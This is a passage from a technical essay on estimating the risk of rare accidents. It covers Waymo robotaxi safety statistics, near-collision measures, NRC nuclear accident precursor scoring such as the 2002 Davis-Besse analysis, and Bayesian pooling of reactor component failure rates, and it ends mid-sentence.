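With so few deaths, Waymo can look safer or more dangerous than human drivers depending on when the rate is calculated. Zipper quotes Matthew Raifman, a road-safety researcher at Berkeley, who divided 127 million miles by two deaths and found that Waymo did worse than the average American driver, who covers about 80 million miles per death. Nine months later, the same calculation gave one death per 136 million miles, and Waymo did better. Neither result is reliable, because Waymo had driven too few miles. Raifman and Waymo's director of safety research both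 agreed that the mileage was too low for clear conclusions, and Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, estimated that a clear comparison would take about 2 billion miles.

The national death rate is also an awkward benchmark because it includes freeways and rural roads. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), gives a local rate. In the cities where Waymo operated, excluding freeways, it counted 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles of human driving, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This rate is higher than the national one partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash. At this rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles, with a 6% chance of being in two or fewer. On the December estimate,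 with three fatal crashes, the chance of three or fewer is 4%, but one uncounted crash would raise it to 10%. The record therefore suggests fewer deaths than with human drivers, but it is not conclusive.

Counting only the deaths that Waymo's cars caused would give zero in 271 million miles, with an upper limit of 1.1 per 100 million miles, almost exactly the human figure. But the human figure includes deaths in crashes where the driver was not at fault. Excluding those would lower the benchmark, so Waymo would need more miles to beat it.

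All these calculations assume that a single version of the software drove all 271 million miles. Waymo updates its software often, and Koopman told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after a major update. Waymo pools the versions because splitting the data would indeed weaken every comparison, but the pooled data reflect the average performance of past versions more than that of the version now on the road.

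### What the record shows about injuries

For less severe harms, the numbers are large enough to be convincing. Waymo compares its crashes with police records for human drivers in the same areas, giving more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It counts every crash in which its car made contact with something, regardless of fault. The counts below are calculated from Waymo's published percentages, and the intervals are calculated as if the human rate were known exactly.

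| Worst result of the crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79% to 85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% (77% to 85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% (85% to 99%) |

The intervals leave out errors in the benchmark, which may be larger than the statistical errors. People report only about two-thirds of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo scales up the human injury count using a national estimate that may not fit each city. It doesn't adjust the human counts of airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably favors the human drivers. The serious-injury count can also err in Waymo's favor, because Waymo records a crash as "unknown" if it doesn't obtain the police report.

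The IIHS study reached a similar result with a different method. Teoh and colleagues read the descriptions of 736 crashes of driverless and supervised test vehicles from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Only 22% met that standard. Waymo had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a ratio of 0.32 (95% interval 0.25 to 0.40). For crashes with non-fatal injuries, the ratio was 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32). The judgements were subjective, but the researchers counted every "maybe" against the driverless cars.

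Austin was the exception, with 3.6 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 3.48 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 3% higher (4% in the press release, IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026)), but it was based on only two crashes in little more than half a million miles. That is compatible with a true rate anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to almost four times it. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes there than human drivers would have had.

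The same study recorded no fatal Waymo crashes in 50 million miles. Human drivers would be expected to have about 1.1 over that distance, with a one in three chance of having none. The absence of deaths is therefore nearly worthless as evidence about the risk of fatal crashes, although the distance is ample for judging crashes in general.

### Whether fewer minor crashes mean fewer deaths

The idea that minor and severe accidents rise and fall together, often drawn as an "accident triangle", has a physical basis on the road. The energy of an impact grows with the square of speed, so a car that brakes early enough to hit at 20 miles per hour instead of 40 hits with a quarter of the energy. Earlier braking turns some crashes into near misses, some serious injuries into bruises, and presumably some deaths into injuries. Waymo describes the change in a vehicle's speed during a collision as one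 of the best predictors of injury. In 41% of its reported collisions with other vehicles or fixed objects, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mile per hour.

Waymo's cars also have no human driver who might drink, text or speed, and those habits are leading causes of fatal crashes. In a simulation of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, Waymo's software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about fatal crashes that human drivers cause, but it can't cover deaths that only a driverless car would cause.

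The reduction, however, is very uneven across types of crash. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers would have had (15 instead of 404), but only 48% fewer front-to-rear ones (88 instead of 169). A car can do little to avoid being hit from behind. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 Waymo crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that involved an injury or an airbag, and in 48 of them another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind. In head-on crashes, where the two vehicles' speeds add together, Waymo had 9 airbag deployments against an expected 13, a difference that is not statistically significant. The overall reduction of 82% is weak evidence of a reduction in deaths if most deaths occur in the types of crash that improved least.

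Severe crashes may be more likely to be fatal when they involve driverless cars. Two of the three crashes in the "serious injury or death" row are probably the fatal ones in San Francisco and Tempe, whereas about one such crash in ten is fatal among human drivers, judging by the IIHS rate. Three crashes are far too few to establish a difference, but they don't support treating the 95% reduction in these crashes as a 95% reduction in deaths. For deaths alone, the estimate is two against an expected six, and the interval runs from 96% fewer to about 20% more.

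Almost half of the Waymos in the IIHS sample (31 of 64) were empty, so there were fewer people to hurt. This can't explain the whole improvement, since airbags inflate in empty cars too and Waymo's airbag crashes fell by as much as its injury crashes. Henry Liu, who directs the University of Michigan's center for transportation technology, suspects that robotaxi passengers are less likely to wear seat belts, which would make a given impact deadlier. Someone was unbelted in 5 of the sample's 33 occupied cars.

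Driverless cars also fail in ways that human drivers seldom do. In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway it was not qualified to use, and it stopped in a traffic lane. Two minutes later an SUV swerved around it and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. The two passengers complained only of back pain. Because nothing touched the Waymo, the company's counting rule excludes a crash like this from the comparison, and would have excluded it even if the passengers had died.

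### Why disengagements are a poor indicator

Before companies removed the human driver, the most often quoted measure of progress was the disengagement rate, which is how often the test driver takes control from the software or the software hands it back. California required companies to report the rate each year. It fell steeply as the technology improved, which seemed to show that the cars were getting safer.

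The relevant measure is how often the car would have crashed if nobody had taken over. This is the disengagement rate multiplied by the share of disengagements that would otherwise have ended in a crash, plus the rate of crashes that the driver failed to prevent. Suppose a test car has one disengagement every 1,000 miles, and one in 1,000 of these averts a crash. Without its driver, it would crash about once every million miles. Suppose the company then fixes the harmless causes, such as hesitation at junctions, and tells its drivers not to step in needlessly. Disengagements drop to one every 10,000 miles, but one in 50 now averts a crash. Without its driver, the car would now crash about once every 500,000 miles, twice as often as before, even though its disengagement rate has fallen by 90%.

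Kalra and Paddock describe how developers try to estimate the missing share by working out, after each takeover, what the car would have done otherwise. But developers rely on their own simulations for this, and the published rate doesn't include the results. The rate also depends on where a company tests. Liu says about 95% of disengagements and accidents happen in situations that are routine for a human, so a company can improve its rate just by testing on streets its software handles well.

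In California's reports for 2022, Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had about 96,000 test miles per disengagement and Waymo about 17,000. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian, who landed under a Cruise car. The car stopped, then pulled over to the curb and dragged her about 20 feet. General Motors closed Cruise the following year. Cruise's fivefold lead in miles per disengagement did not predict this failure, and a test driver would have been very unlikely to let the car pull away with someone underneath. One accident doesn't prove that Cruise was more dangerous than Waymo, and Cruise did not publish the mileage needed for a proper comparison.

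Once a car has no driver, how often a driver takes the wheel can't be used as a safety indicator. Remote staff still advise Waymo's cars when they get stuck, but a request for advice is different from a driver taking the wheel, and nobody outside the company knows how often these requests occur.

### Measuring how close a near-collision came

Near-collisions have an advantage over disengagements, because an observer can measure them from outside the car without anyone's judgement of what might have happened. Traffic engineers call them conflicts. The commonest measure is time to collision, the time left before two vehicles touch if neither changes speed or direction. For a car following another in the same lane it is

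$$\text{TTC} = \frac{\text{gap}}{\text{speed of follower} - \text{speed of leader}}.$$

A car travelling at 30 miles per hour covers 44 feet a second, so at 66 feet from a stationary vehicle its time to collision is 1.5 seconds. Researchers often call an encounter a serious conflict if its lowest time to collision is below about 1.5 seconds. Where paths cross, they may instead use post-encroachment time, which is the interval between one vehicle leaving the crossing point and the other reaching it. Like time to collision, it falls to zero when the vehicles touch.

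Time to collision doesn't capture every danger. If one car follows six feet behind another at the same speed, the time to collision is infinite, though the slightest braking by the front car would cause a crash. The measure also doesn't indicate who would survive, because it can be one second whether the cars are closing at 10 miles per hour or at 60.

The simplest way to use conflicts is to count them and multiply by the number of crashes per conflict. That ratio has to come from crash records, which for driverless cars would mean the records of human drivers, and it may not apply to a computer. A computer that reliably brakes at the last moment may have many short times to collision but few crashes, while one that brakes gently but sometimes fails to detect a truck may have more crashes despite fewer short times to collision.

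### From close calls to contact

Extreme value theory can estimate crashes without using a ratio taken from elsewhere. Hydrologists use it to estimate floods higher than any on record. Its central result is that, for a very wide range of quantities, the values beyond a high enough threshold approximately follow one family of curves, the generalized Pareto distribution, whatever the shape of the rest of the data.

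For traffic, an analyst picks a threshold u, such as 1.5 seconds, and keeps only the encounters that came closer than that. Let y be how far an encounter went past the threshold, so that a time of 1.1 seconds gives y = 0.4. The theory then says that

$$P(\text{an encounter goes further than } y) = \left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi},$$

where σ sets the scale and ξ the shape of the tail. The analyst estimates both from the close calls. Contact happens when the time reaches zero, which is y = u, so putting u into the formula gives the chance that a close call becomes a crash. Multiplying by the number of close calls in a year gives the expected number of crashes.

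The difficulty lies in the shape. Take 1,000 close calls a year, a threshold of 1.5 seconds and a scale of 0.3 seconds:

| Shape ξ | Chance that a close call ends in contact | Crashes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.7% | 17 |
| 0 (an exponential curve) | 0.67% | 7 |
| −0.1 | 0.10% | 1 |
| −0.2 | 0 | 0 |

When ξ is near zero, its standard error is about one over the square root of the number of close calls. With a hundred close calls, the margin of error is therefore about 0.2 either way, and every row of the table fits the data. Halving that margin takes about 400 close calls, and even then the data behind a forecast of seven crashes would also be consistent with one or seventeen.

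Songchitruksa and Tarko (2006), in *The extreme value theory approach to safety estimation*, compared such forecasts with recorded crashes. They measured post-encroachment times between vehicles crossing at right angles at intersections with traffic lights, and used them to estimate each intersection's crash rate without its crash history. At 7 of 12 intersections, the estimate fell within the 95% interval based on recorded crashes. This is encouraging for a method that used no crash data, but exact estimates would be expected to fall within the interval at about 11. The estimates were very uncertain because the observation period was short. In a simulation, they found that three to six weeks of observation would give about the same precision as four years of crash counts.

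More observation reduces only the statistical part of the error. The curve describes encounters in which somebody noticed the danger and reacted, with varying amounts of time to spare. If most crashes come from the same kind of encounter with slightly less time, extending the curve to zero time is reasonable. But if most involve drivers who never looked up, or software that failed to detect an object, the vehicles go from ordinary driving to impact without slowing, and the close calls belong to a different population from the crashes. An analyst can check for this using ordinary crashes, which are common enough to compare with the close calls.

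The formula only estimates collisions. To estimate deaths, the analyst must also estimate the speed of each impact and then use injury data from crashes of human-driven cars to estimate the chance that it would kill someone. Waymo's fatal crashes would be hard to predict this way. In Tempe, a motorcycle first ran into a car that was yielding, which a conflict study could have captured, but the rider died after a second vehicle struck him less than a second later.

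## US nuclear plants: scoring near-accidents with a causal model

There are far fewer nuclear plant accidents to learn from than car accidents. Regulators most want to prevent core damage, in which the reactor's fuel loses its cooling, overheats and begins to melt. The United States has had one major accident of this kind at a commercial power plant, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. The country now has 95 operating reactors, according to Nuclear News' *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026). If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year, there would be about one accident a century. At that rate, it would take about 7,000 years to collect the 68 accidents needed to test an indicator associated with twice the risk.

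Malfunctions that could have led to core damage are much more common than core damage itself. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has studied them systematically since 1979, using a causal model to estimate how close each one came to causing an accident.

### How the program began

The 1975 *Reactor Safety Study* was the first probabilistic risk assessment of commercial nuclear power. It listed sequences of failures that could damage a core and estimated how likely each was. In 1978, a group that reviewed the study recommended that the NRC analyze real malfunctions in the same way. The agency set up its Accident Sequence Precursor Program in the summer of 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, according to Sattison's *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (2004).

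At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The same kind of valve had stuck open 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, without damaging the core. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2020) puts the chance that the Davis-Besse event would have ended in core damage at 1 in 1,000.

The program's first major report came out in 1982 and covered 1969 to 1979. Its analysts reviewed about 19,400 event reports and found 169 precursors. They estimated that severe core damage would occur 2.3 × 10⁻³ times per reactor-year, or about once every 435 reactor-years.

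Two events from that period have much higher scores than nearly all the others. In 1975, an engineer at Browns Ferry in Alabama used a candle to check for air leaks and started a fire that disabled all of one reactor's emergency core cooling systems. The NRC puts the chance of core damage at 0.4. In 1978, faulty instruments at Rancho Seco in California indicated to operators that the steam generators held enough water when they were running dry. This event scored 0.3. Most of the others on the NRC's list of serious precursors score 0.03 or less.

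The second report, on 1980 and 1981, found 58 precursors but estimated a core damage frequency of 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, about one-fourteenth of the first report's estimate. Sattison attributes the drop to more reliable systems and added protection. But a few events make up so much of the total that two years without an event like Browns Ferry would lower the estimate considerably even if the plants had not changed.

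### From a malfunction to a score

The law requires plant operators to report any failure of a safety function. The NRC received 165 such reports in 2024 and set aside 141 at the first screening, according to its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025). Nine of the remaining 24 were precursors, and an inspection found a tenth that nobody had reported.

To score an event, analysts start with an event tree for the plant. The tree begins with an initiating event, such as the loss of outside electricity, and branches at each safety function according to whether it works. Every path ends with the core either safe or damaged. A fault tree shows which component failures and human errors would disable each function. Many of the probabilities come from operating records pooled across plants. Analysts multiply the probabilities along each path, then add up the results for the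 paths that end in core damage to get the total probability of core damage.

The analysts then change the model to match what happened. Equipment that failed gets a failure probability of 1. Equipment that worked, or that nobody needed, keeps its normal failure probability, because it might have failed that day. Suppose a plant loses outside power and one of its two emergency generators doesn't start. If the other generator fails one time in 50, and operators then fail to restore power in time in one case out of ten, the score is

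$$1 \times \frac{1}{50} \times \frac{1}{10} = \frac{1}{500}.$$

This is the event's conditional core damage probability. Often, though, equipment is broken for weeks or months and no initiating event occurs. In that case the score is the extra risk the plant ran in the meantime:

$$\Delta\text{CDP} = P(\text{core damage} \mid \text{equipment broken}) - P(\text{core damage} \mid \text{equipment normal}),$$

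with both probabilities covering the period when the equipment was broken.

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* classes events that score at least 1 in a million as precursors, at least 1 in 10,000 as important and at least 1 in 1,000 as significant. The precursor threshold can be higher for initiating events, because it also depends on how well the plant would cope with a standard loss of cooling. A transformer fire at Waterford in Louisiana in March 2024 scored 6 in a million but didn't count as a precursor, because that plant's threshold is 18 in a million. Four months later, a power loss at South Texas qualified with a score of 4 in a million.

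### Davis-Besse in 2002

In February 2002, the operator of Davis-Besse found that leaking coolant had corroded a cavity through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid. Only the stainless steel lining held in the pressure over an area of about 16.5 square inches. The leak had probably lasted six to eight years.

The operator found two more faults that autumn. If a pipe or the vessel breaks, pumps first cool the core with water from a storage tank. When the tank runs low, they recirculate the spilled water from a sump at the bottom of the building. At Davis-Besse, debris and unsuitable paint could have clogged the sump's screen, and debris in the water could have wrecked the high-pressure pumps.

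No accident occurred, but all three faults had existed together for at least a year. The NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) estimated the risk over the year before the discovery. Experts judged how large the cavity might have been and how fast it might have grown, and engineers calculated when the lining would burst. They arrived at about a 3% chance of a large leak during the year, compared with 5 in a million for a sound plant. The analysts entered this as 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. They gave the sump a 0.2 chance of clogging after a large leak, and the operators a 0.8 chance of failing to restore cooling if it did. Over the 8,760 hours of a year, this gives

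$$3.0 \times 10^{-6} \times 8{,}760 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 \approx 0.0042.$$

The other main paths work the same way:

| Path to core damage | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Large leak, sump clogs, no recovery | 0.026 × 0.2 × 0.8 | 0.0042 |
| Large leak, operators fail to start recirculation | 0.026 × 0.01 | 0.0003 |
| Medium leak, operators fail to cool the plant quickly, pumps fail | 0.015 × 0.06 × 1 | 0.0009 |
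| Medium leak, sump clogs, no recovery | 0.015 × 0.03 × 0.5 | 0.0002 |
| Small leak, operators fail to cool the plant, pumps fail | 0.17 × 0.001 × 1 | 0.0002 |
| All paths, including minor ones | | 0.0062 |

Subtracting the plant's normal risk of 0.00006 leaves a score of about 0.006, six times the threshold for a significant precursor.

The lid fault scores 6 in 10,000 on its own, the pumps 3 in a million and the sump 1 in a million. Scored together, the three faults come to ten times the sum of those scores, because a leak had become likely in a plant that could no longer rely on its cooling. An indicator that counted faults or added up separate scores would have missed this increase.

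The score is still uncertain. It ranged from 0.003 to 0.03 under different assumptions about the lid, and it would have fallen to 0.002 if the sump had been as reliable as in the standard model. Davis-Besse would have been a significant precursor in every case.

### What a falling or flat count shows

The number of precursors has fallen. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2018 Annual Report* (2019) counted 138 in the decade to 2018 and found a decreasing trend. In the decade to 2024 there were 74, the fewest in any ten-year period since the program began, with no significant trend (p = 0.6).

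The NRC took the decline in the first decade as evidence that its oversight was effective. It drew the same conclusion from the 2024 results because no group of precursors had increased significantly. But an increase could easily have gone undetected. By Schoenfeld's formula, 74 events give an 80% chance of detecting a change between the two halves of the decade only if the rate almost doubles. Two of the 74 events account for about 65% of the total estimated risk, and two events are too few to show any trend.

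The total number of precursors can stay flat while the number of serious ones changes. The NRC's *Results, Trends, and Insights of the Accident Sequence Precursor Program* found no significant trend in all precursors from 2003 to 2012 (p = 0.32). But there was one important precursor from 2003 to 2009 and seven from 2010 to 2012, a significant increase (p = 0.004). No more had occurred by the time of the 2018 report. The total consists mostly of minor precursors, which may have different causes from the few that carry most of the risk.

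Comparisons over longer periods are even harder because the NRC has repeatedly revised its screening rules and plant models. Sattison therefore warns against inferring overall risk trends from the program's reports. Deliberate concealment is less of a concern, since the NRC has resident inspectors at every plant and Sattison considers compliance with the reporting law almost complete.

The count can also miss faults for years. Of the 90 precursors in the decade to 2018 that involved broken or degraded equipment, 26% had existed for at least ten years before anyone found them. A low count may mean that a plant has few faults or that nobody has found its faults yet.

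### Adding up the scores

An obvious way to estimate the core damage frequency is to add up the scores and divide by the years of operation. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, set out the reasoning. For a set S of precursors observed over T reactor-years,

$$\text{core damage frequency} \approx \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i \in S} \text{CCDP}_i.$$

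An event with a score of 0.01 counts as a hundredth of an accident, and a hundred such events should produce one accident on average.

The objection is that this sum can count the same accident more than once. Suppose a plant loses outside power once every ten years, its backup fails one time in 100, and losing both damages the core. The true frequency is one accident per 1,000 reactor-years, during which outside power is lost about 100 times. The backup works in 99 of those losses, which score 0.01 each, for a total of 0.99. It fails in the other, and that accident scores 1. The sum is 1.99 for one accident.

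Broken equipment can add a third count. If the backup fails one time in 100 because it is out of order 1% of the time, it is down for ten of the 1,000 reactor-years. One power loss is expected in those ten years. Scoring the backup's outages as precursors therefore adds another 0.99, bringing the sum to nearly 3.

Wheatley and colleagues note that giving the Three Mile Island accident a score of 1 leads to over-counting. In their estimate for the United States, the accident contributes 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, almost as much as all the other precursors together (2.5 × 10⁻⁴).

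Bayesian methods offer a way around the problem. The risk analyst Vicki Bier and co-authors worked on such methods for precursor data in the 1990s, and Johnson and Rasmuson (1996), in *The US NRC's accident sequence precursor program*, developed one for estimating core damage frequency. The basic idea is to use each event as evidence about the steps in the model, instead of as a fraction of an accident. In a simple version, the analyst starts with a weak prior for the rate of power losses and another for the backup's failure probability. After n power losses in T reactor-years, with k backup failures, the estimated accident frequency is

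$$\frac{n + \tfrac{1}{2}}{T} \times \frac{k + \tfrac{1}{2}}{n + 1}.$$

The halves and the 1 come from the priors. In the example, 100 power losses and one backup failure in 1,000 reactor-years give an estimate of 0.0015, compared with the true value of 0.001. With ten times as much data in the same proportions, the estimate is 0.00105. Each power loss and each backup failure updates only its own step, and only once, so no event is counted twice.

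The prior matters more when failures are rare. If the backup had worked all 100 times, the estimate would be 0.0005, which depends entirely on the half-failure the prior adds. The formula also assumes that a power loss doesn't make the backup more likely to fail.

### Comparing the scores with real accidents

Wheatley and colleagues count five reactors with core damage in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three at Fukushima Daiichi. That is a frequency of 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, with a 95% interval of about 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³. International guidelines recommend a modelled frequency of at most 10⁻⁴ for older plants and 10⁻⁵ for new ones.

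If the true frequency had been 10⁻⁴ throughout, the chance of five or more accidents would have been 2%. But a single earthquake and tsunami caused all three at Fukushima. Counting those as one leaves three accidents, and the chance of three or more is 19% at 10⁻⁴ but only 1 in 2,000 at 10⁻⁵. The historical record is therefore compatible with 10⁻⁴, the limit for older plants, but not with an average of 10⁻⁵. Plants may have reached 10⁻⁵ since then, because many have added safety systems.

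The near-accident scores agree better with the record. The expected figures below are the frequencies that Wheatley and colleagues estimated, multiplied by the reactor-years in each region. They exclude the major accidents and, for Japan, the near-accidents from the same tsunami.

| Region | Reactor-years | Accidents expected from the scores | Accidents that occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4,300 | 1.1 | 1 |
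| Northern and Western Europe, Canada | 5,500 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Japan, Korea, India | 2,800 | 0.4 | 1 (three reactors) |
| Eastern Europe and former Soviet Union | 2,300 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Total | 14,900 | 3.2 | 3 (five reactors) |

This is encouraging, because the expected figures don't include the accidents themselves. But three accidents are compatible with a true expected number from 0.6 to 8.8, so the scores could be almost three times too low or five times too high. The scores for plants outside the United States are also very rough, because Wheatley and colleagues converted them from severity ratings. Double counting may have raised some scores.

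The American record since 1980 is a weaker check. The scores imply about 0.2 accidents in 3,440 reactor-years, and none occurred. At 95% confidence, this rules out only a true frequency more than about 15 times the estimate.

The accident record is long enough, however, to rule out the 1982 report's figure for later years. At 2.3 × 10⁻³ per reactor-year, about eight accidents would be expected, and the chance of having none is less than 1 in 2,000. Either the plants became safer after Three Mile Island or the first estimate was too high. If double counting had inflated that estimate threefold, the corrected rate would give 2.6 expected accidents and about a 7% chance of none, so the accident record is not enough to determine how much of the apparent improvement was real.

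### Justifying an indicator by its mechanism

Scores for individual events are even harder to check. Testing whether events that score 1 in 1,000 really lead to core damage that often would take thousands of them. The case for trusting a score rests mainly on the causal model behind it, which splits an unobservable probability into several that people can measure. For an accident that requires A, then B, then C,

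$$P(\text{accident}) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A) \times P(C \mid A, B).$$

Each step happens, or can be made to happen, far more often than the accident. Operators can count power losses and test generators every month. At Davis-Besse, the operator had the high-pressure pumps tested in a laboratory with debris in the water, and they failed fairly quickly. Showing directly that an accident has at most a 1 in a million chance per reactor-year would take 3 million reactor-years without one. If the accident requires three independent failures, each with a 1 in 100 chance, about 300 trials of each step without a failure would support a bound of 1 in 100 for that step.

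A causal model is a better basis for an indicator than correlation with a few past accidents, and it helps engineers see what to fix. But someone has to test every step in the model. Before the heart-drug trial CAST, nobody had shown that suppressing extra beats saved lives. There was a similar gap in the modeling of the Davis-Besse sump. The NRC's standard models used a sump failure probability of 5 in 100,000 for all reactors of this type, taken from a 1989 study. The *Reactor Safety Study* had used 1 in a million with no significant explanation. Changing the number a hundredfold hardly affected the calculated risk of an intact plant, so there seemed little reason to investigate it. The NRC eventually put the probability that the Davis-Besse sump would fail in a large leak at 0.2, which was 4,000 times the standard figure.

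Shared causes are another weakness. Routine tests usually measure how often B fails on an ordinary day, but the model needs the probability that B fails when A has already happened. A large leak can create the debris that clogs a sump, so the NRC gave the sump a failure probability of 0.2 after a large leak but only 0.003 after a small one. Even a slight dependence matters, as it does with redundant software. If two generators each fail one time in 100, and 5% of each one's failures come from a cause that disables both, they will fail together about six times as often as independent generators would. At Fukushima, the earthquake and tsunami overwhelmed defences at several reactors at once.

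Errors in the steps also multiply. Suppose a model has five steps, and each estimate could be wrong by a factor of 3 in either direction. If the errors are independent, some will partly cancel, and the overall uncertainty is a factor of

$$3^{\sqrt{5}} \approx 12.$$

If all five err in the same direction by the full amount, the factor is 3⁵ = 243. If the estimate is 1 in a million, the true probability could then be anywhere from 1 in 243 million to about 1 in 4,000. Even with a correlation of only 0.5 between the errors, the factor is about 70. Errors are likely to be correlated if the same experts estimate every step, as can happen in causal models of AI misuse, or if all the data come from tests under favorable conditions.

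None of these ranges allows for a scenario that the model leaves out. Before anyone knew about the cavity at Davis-Besse, the recognized danger was that a cracked nozzle might shoot out of the lid. The NRC later calculated that this alone would have added about 5 in 100,000 to the risk over a year. Over six weeks, that comes to 6 in a million, which the NRC describes as comparable to the estimate behind the decision to let the plant operate. The full score was about 120 times the yearly figure, so even a perfectly accurate calculation for the nozzles would have missed most of the danger.

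Precursors can at least reveal such gaps before an accident does. The NRC lists "partial validation" of risk assessment among the program's objectives. The validation is only partial because scores computed from the models cannot validate them, although events missing from the models can show where they are incomplete. According to NRC figures cited by Wheatley and colleagues, the agency's models did not capture 30% of the precursors between 2000 and 2010. Analysts can add each newly discovered scenario, but they cannot prove that the list is complete.

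Wheatley and colleagues consider risk models more useful for comparing designs than for stating how safe a plant is overall. If an engineer uses the same model to compare a plant with and without an extra pump, many of the errors affect both estimates equally and cancel out. A claim that core damage has a probability below 1 in 100,000 per year is subject to the full effect of every error and omission in the model.

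## Reactor components: pooling sparse failure records across plants

A causal model of a reactor accident needs a failure rate for every pump, valve and generator, but one plant's records are often too sparse to estimate it. If a plant's emergency generator has run for ten years without a failure, dividing failures by years gives an implausible rate of zero, and the zero-failure bound gives only an upper limit of 0.3 failures a year. But a hundred similar plants might have had ten failures among them over the same ten years, or one per 100 plant-years.

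Analysts who use that average for every plant assume that all the generators are equally reliable. Hierarchical pooling instead estimates each plant's rate partly from its own record and partly from the other plants' records, with weights that depend on how much the plants seem to differ.

### The gamma-Poisson model

Each plant i has its own failure rate λᵢ, and its number of failures xᵢ in tᵢ years follows a Poisson distribution, the usual one for independent events at a constant rate. The rates themselves come from a gamma distribution that all the plants share, a flexible curve over the positive numbers with two parameters, a and b:

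$$x_i \sim \text{Poisson}(\lambda_i t_i), \qquad \lambda_i \sim \text{Gamma}(a, b).$$

The average rate in this population is a/b. The smaller a is, the more the plants differ relative to that average.

If a and b are known, the shared curve serves as the prior for any one plant. Multiplying it by the probability of x failures in t years, and leaving out constants, gives

$$\lambda^{a-1}e^{-b\lambda} \times \lambda^{x}e^{-t\lambda} = \lambda^{a+x-1}e^{-(b+t)\lambda}.$$

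This is another gamma curve, with a + x in place of a and b + t in place of b. Its mean is the pooled estimate:

$$\frac{a+x}{b+t} = \frac{b}{b+t}\cdot\frac{a}{b} + \frac{t}{b+t}\cdot\frac{x}{t}.$$

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the population's rate and the plant's own. In effect, the other plants contribute *a* failures in *b* years of operation.

If a = 0.5 and b = 50 years, the average rate is 0.010 a year. Ten years without a failure lower a plant's estimate only to 0.5/60, or 0.0083. One failure in those ten years would raise it to 0.025, a quarter of the 0.1 estimated from the plant's own record alone. For the plant with no failures, the 95% upper limit is 0.032 a year, about a tenth of the limit from its own record. The other plants' data alone give a limit of 0.038, so they account for nearly all of the improvement.

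A bad plant can therefore look much better than it is. In this population, about one plant in 40 has a rate above 0.05 failures a year. A plant with a rate of 0.05 has a 61% chance of going ten years without a failure, and if it does, the pooled estimate will be a sixth of its true rate. Statisticians usually judge these methods by their total error over all plants, as *Performance of empirical Bayes estimation techniques used in probabilistic risk assessment* does with simulated and real nuclear data. That total can be low even when the errors are large at the few plants that matter most.

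### Twenty-three records of lost power

Kelly and Atwood (2008), in *Bayesian Modeling of Population Variability*, applied the model to 23 records of how often US nuclear plants lost outside electricity, taken from a study for the NRC. The records contain 29 losses in 332 years, and eight of them contain none. The best-fitting curve has a = 2.1 and b = 23 years, with an average of 0.09 losses a year. Putting those values into the formula gives the pooled estimates for individual records:

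| Record | Its own rate per year | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No losses in 26.3 years | 0 | 0.043 |
| No losses in 10.1 years | 0 | 0.063 |
| 1 loss in 13.1 years | 0.077 | 0.086 |
| 1 loss in 3.9 years | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| 3 losses in 10.9 years | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| 5 losses in 21.5 years | 0.23 | 0.16 |

Pooling changes the plants' ranking as well as their estimated rates. A plant with five losses in 21.5 years has a lower raw rate than one with three in 10.9 years, but its pooled estimate is higher because its longer record is stronger evidence that it is worse than average.

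Even 29 losses are too few to estimate precisely how much the plants differ. Kelly and Atwood found that the data are consistent with almost no variation between plants, in which case the spread in the middle column would be mostly chance.

### Estimating the shared curve

Analysts must also estimate a and b from the failure records. In *On a Two-Stage Bayesian Procedure for Determining Failure Rates from Experiential Data*, Kaplan (1983) proposed using Bayes' theorem twice. The analyst lists many candidate population curves, gives each a prior weight, and adjusts the weights according to how well each curve fits the other plants' records. The weighted average of the curves becomes the prior for the plant of interest, which the analyst then updates with that plant's own record. Using a finite list replaced difficult integrals with sums, and several US utilities had risk assessments done with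 this method.

A list of two curves shows how this works. Both have an average of 0.01 failures a year, but the first has a = 0.5 and b = 50, while the second has a = 5 and b = 500, which makes the plants' failure rates much more alike. Each curve starts with a weight of 50%. Suppose 100 plants have ten failures between them in ten years. If the failures occurred at ten different plants, the weight on the first curve falls to 30%. If they occurred in pairs at five plants, it rises to 98%, because repeated failures at the same plants are evidence that failure rates vary from plant to plant.

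Empirical Bayes is a shortcut that picks one curve and treats it as known. For the gamma-Poisson model, the probability of a plant's record, averaged over its possible failure rates, is

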